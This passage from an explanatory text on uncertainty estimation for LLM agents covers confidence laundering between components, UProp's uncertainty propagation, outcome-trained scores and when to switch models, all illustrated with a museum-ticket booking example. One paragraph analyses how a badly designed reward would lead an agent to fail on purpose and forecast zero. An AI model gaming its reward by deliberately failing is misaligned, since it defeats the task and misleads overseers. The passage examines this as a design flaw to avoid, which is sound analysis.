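The tasks and models differ, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. The two scores with the best results both need finished runs, and an agent can't simply repeat a task that sends a message or buys a ticket. It could, however, repeat the price search and buy the ticket only once.

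Disagreement may also appear long before the runs end. Mehta found that runs most often first diverged at the second step, and for a Llama model this happened on about half of the questions. An agent might therefore start several runs, compare them after two steps and finish only one. That would take much less computation than ten full runs, but the early divergence might also come from harmless differences in search order.

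### What gets lost between components

A run often passes through several components, such as a planner, a search tool and a program that fills in forms. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that each one usually passes on its decision without the doubt behind it. They compare two states of an agent that must choose among three search queries:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Entropy |
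|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident agent | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Unsure agent | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

Both agents send query 1 to the search tool, and nothing in the query shows that the second agent nearly chose something else.

The same thing can happen to the museum price. Suppose the search component finds 22 euros on one page and 18 on another, selects the first by a small margin and reports "Adult ticket: 22 euros". The booking component receives a statement with no sign of conflict. If it scores its own answer by token probability, it will get a high score for copying the number correctly. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering. The booking component can check the price again, but it can't recover the rejected alternative from the summary.

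One proposal is to pass on part of the first model's hidden state along with its decision. In a test of how much information about uncertainty each kind of message preserves, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered HotpotQA questions with web search, 20 times per question. A question was labelled uncertain if its answers varied widely in meaning. A predictor that received the answer and the hidden state identified the uncertain questions better than predictors that received the answer alone, the answer with a numerical score, or the answer with a written description of the doubt.

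However, the labels measure whether the model's answers vary, not whether they are right. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, a hidden state that predicts variation well would still mark that answer as certain. Passing hidden states also requires access to the first model's internals and a second component that can read them, which rules out most closed models. Shi and colleagues accept that a plain score can be enough when the risk is simple. For an agent that compares sources, the message should at least name the source and include any conflicting answer, such as "22 euros from the museum's page, 18 from a travel blog". The next component can then apply the right recalibration map for that source.

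### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

A later step can look certain only because an earlier one has already made a doubtful choice. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, try to account for this. For a run of two decisions, y₁ and y₂, the idea is

H(y₂) = H(y₂ | y₁) + I(y₂; y₁)

H(y₂), the entropy of the second decision before the first is known, has two parts. H(y₂ | y₁) is the uncertainty that remains once the first decision is known, which Duan and colleagues call intrinsic uncertainty. The mutual information I(y₂; y₁) is the uncertainty that comes from the first decision, which they call extrinsic.

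Suppose a user asks for a ticket to "the National Museum", and the agent is equally likely to choose either of two museums in different cities, where tickets are 22 and 14 euros. Once it has picked a city, it finds the price with certainty. The intrinsic uncertainty of the price is therefore zero, but the uncertainty inherited from the choice of city is 0.69. A score computed only at the second step would not include this inherited uncertainty.

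Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every possible sequence of decisions. UProp takes a shortcut:

1. At each step, the agent samples several possible decisions.
2. It picks one at random, in proportion to its probability, and continues from there to the next step.
3. For each earlier step, the method measures how far the other sampled decisions were from the one picked. The more they differ, the more uncertainty it passes on to later steps.
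4. It adds the intrinsic and inherited parts over all steps, corrects for the length of the run, and averages over several runs.

Duan and colleagues report that their method improves AUROC by 2.3% to 11% over existing uncertainty scores combined across steps. They tested it on operating-system tasks and questions that require several searches, with models including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3. The method's main drawback is that it requires repeated sampling at every step.

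The shortcut's weakness is that its estimate of inherited uncertainty depends only on how varied the earlier decisions were, because the later decision cancels out of the formula. If an agent is uncertain which of two search engines to use, and both lead to the museum's page, UProp counts that uncertainty as uncertainty about the price, even though the price doesn't depend on the choice.

The total also counts the same doubt more than once. In the National Museum example, the entropy of the whole run is 0.69, because the choice of city determines the price. Adding the intrinsic and inherited parts for both steps gives 1.39 before the correction for length. The paper says its total converges to the entropy of the run, but it doesn't in this example. Giving early doubts extra weight may still improve the ranking, since early mistakes affect more of the run, but the result isn't a true entropy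 and can't be converted directly to a probability.

### Scores trained on the outcome of the run

Another approach is to score forecasts by how well they predict the final outcome. The simplest such score is the Brier score, computed over all checkpoints. It can reveal that a forecast is useless even when its TC-ECE looks perfect. For example, recalibration made Llama's forecasts on ALFWorld nearly constant, which brought their TC-ECE below 0.001. Their Brier score was 0.098, worse than the step-number baseline's 0.089.

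*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which computes features of the whole run and uses a simple model to estimate the chance of success from them. Its developers tested it on eight benchmarks and reported good calibration and ranking, including on tasks outside its training data. The survey's own experiments didn't include this method, so they don't show whether it predicts success better than the step number does at each stage of a run.

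Developers can also train a model to predict the eventual outcome from the middle of a run. To get training data, they can stop a run at an intermediate step, let the agent continue from there many times and record how often it succeeds. If seven of ten continuations succeed, the target for that step is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.14. Developers of models for mathematical reasoning already label intermediate steps this way, according to the survey. This method is practical in a simulation that the developers can reset, but not on a live booking site.

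A small number of finished runs can improve calibration. On the survey's HotpotQA data, recalibrating with 25 labelled runs gave a lower TC-ECE than the raw forecasts in about three-quarters of resamples, and recalibrating with 200 did so in almost all of them. As with single answers, recalibration didn't improve the ranking. Improving the ranking would take new information about the run, such as the features used by Holistic Trajectory Calibration.

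The squared-error reward that Damani and colleagues used for single answers could, in principle, train the agent's own forecasts. The agent would earn 1 point for a successful run and lose the average squared error of its forecasts across the steps. Summing the errors instead would encourage the agent to fail on purpose. For example, an agent that has a 50% chance of success and forecasts 50% at each of 20 steps would lose 0.25 points per step, or 5 in total, and expect only 0.5 points from success. It would score higher by failing on purpose and forecasting zero. With the average, forecasting honestly would earn it an expected 0.25 points, compared with zero for failing on purpose.

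A related method in the survey trains the agent to decide when to stop. It rewards the agent for abandoning a run that would have failed and penalizes it for abandoning one that would have succeeded. This trains the stopping decision directly, but it requires knowing how each abandoned run would have ended.

### Switching source in the middle of a task

As with single questions, whether to bring in another source depends on how much it would help. Suppose two runs each have a 40% chance of success. In the first, the agent hasn't yet found the museum's price, and a larger model would raise the chance to 75%. In the second, the agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket, probably for the wrong day, and no model can undo the purchase. Switching to the larger model is worthwhile only in the first run.

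*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls this difference the intervention advantage:

advantage = expected value if the agent switches now − expected value if it continues

The agent should switch to the larger model when p₂ − p₁ > c, where p₁ and p₂ are the small and larger models' chances of success from the current step and c is the cost of switching. This is the deferral rule applied to the rest of the run, and it needs a forecast for each model from the same point. A forecast trained on the small model's runs estimates only p₁, because the larger model would continue the run differently.

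Restarting after a finished run may be better than intervening during it. Li and colleagues compared the two on their research tasks. In one method, the agent stopped to reflect and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80%. In the other, it finished the run and, if its final confidence was below 90%, started again with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. With a similar average number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models and on all three benchmarks.

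The thresholds help explain the result. Halfway through a run, a threshold of 90% flagged 96% of the failing runs, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, barely above the 62% failure rate for all runs. At the end, the same threshold flagged 76% of the failing runs, and 88% of the flagged runs failed. But the two methods differ in more than timing, since restarting begins a new search and tells the agent that its last answer was doubtful, while reflection keeps the old history. Neither method changed the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different source would have been more useful during the run or after it.

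For web research, the evidence supports letting a source finish and then using its final confidence to decide whether to try another. Starting the second source fresh also keeps the first one's mistakes out of its history. For coding, confidence halfway through a run is more informative and restarting may mean undoing changes to files, so the case for switching during the run is stronger, though Li and colleagues didn't test switching on coding tasks.

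Waiting has a downside when the number of steps is limited. In ALFWorld, the first wrong step came about 35% of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the agents were about 85% confident in that step. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got at least as close to the goal as it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* attributes this to the steps spent undoing the error, but harder tasks could also cause both the early errors and the later failures.

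When a task has a step limit, the agent should reserve enough steps for a larger model to finish it. If the larger model needs about 15 steps and the limit is 50, the agent should hand over by step 35, even if its confidence is still high. In ReDAct, calling a larger model at random steps improved results, which suggests that handing over at a fixed step can help even without a good uncertainty score.

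An action the agent can't undo needs its own check, whatever the score of the run. Before paying for the ticket, the museum agent can compare the price, day and museum with the user's request and consult a second source about anything doubtful. It can still switch tools or models then without having to repair anything. It needs a score only for the details of the purchase, which it can check much as it would a single answer.
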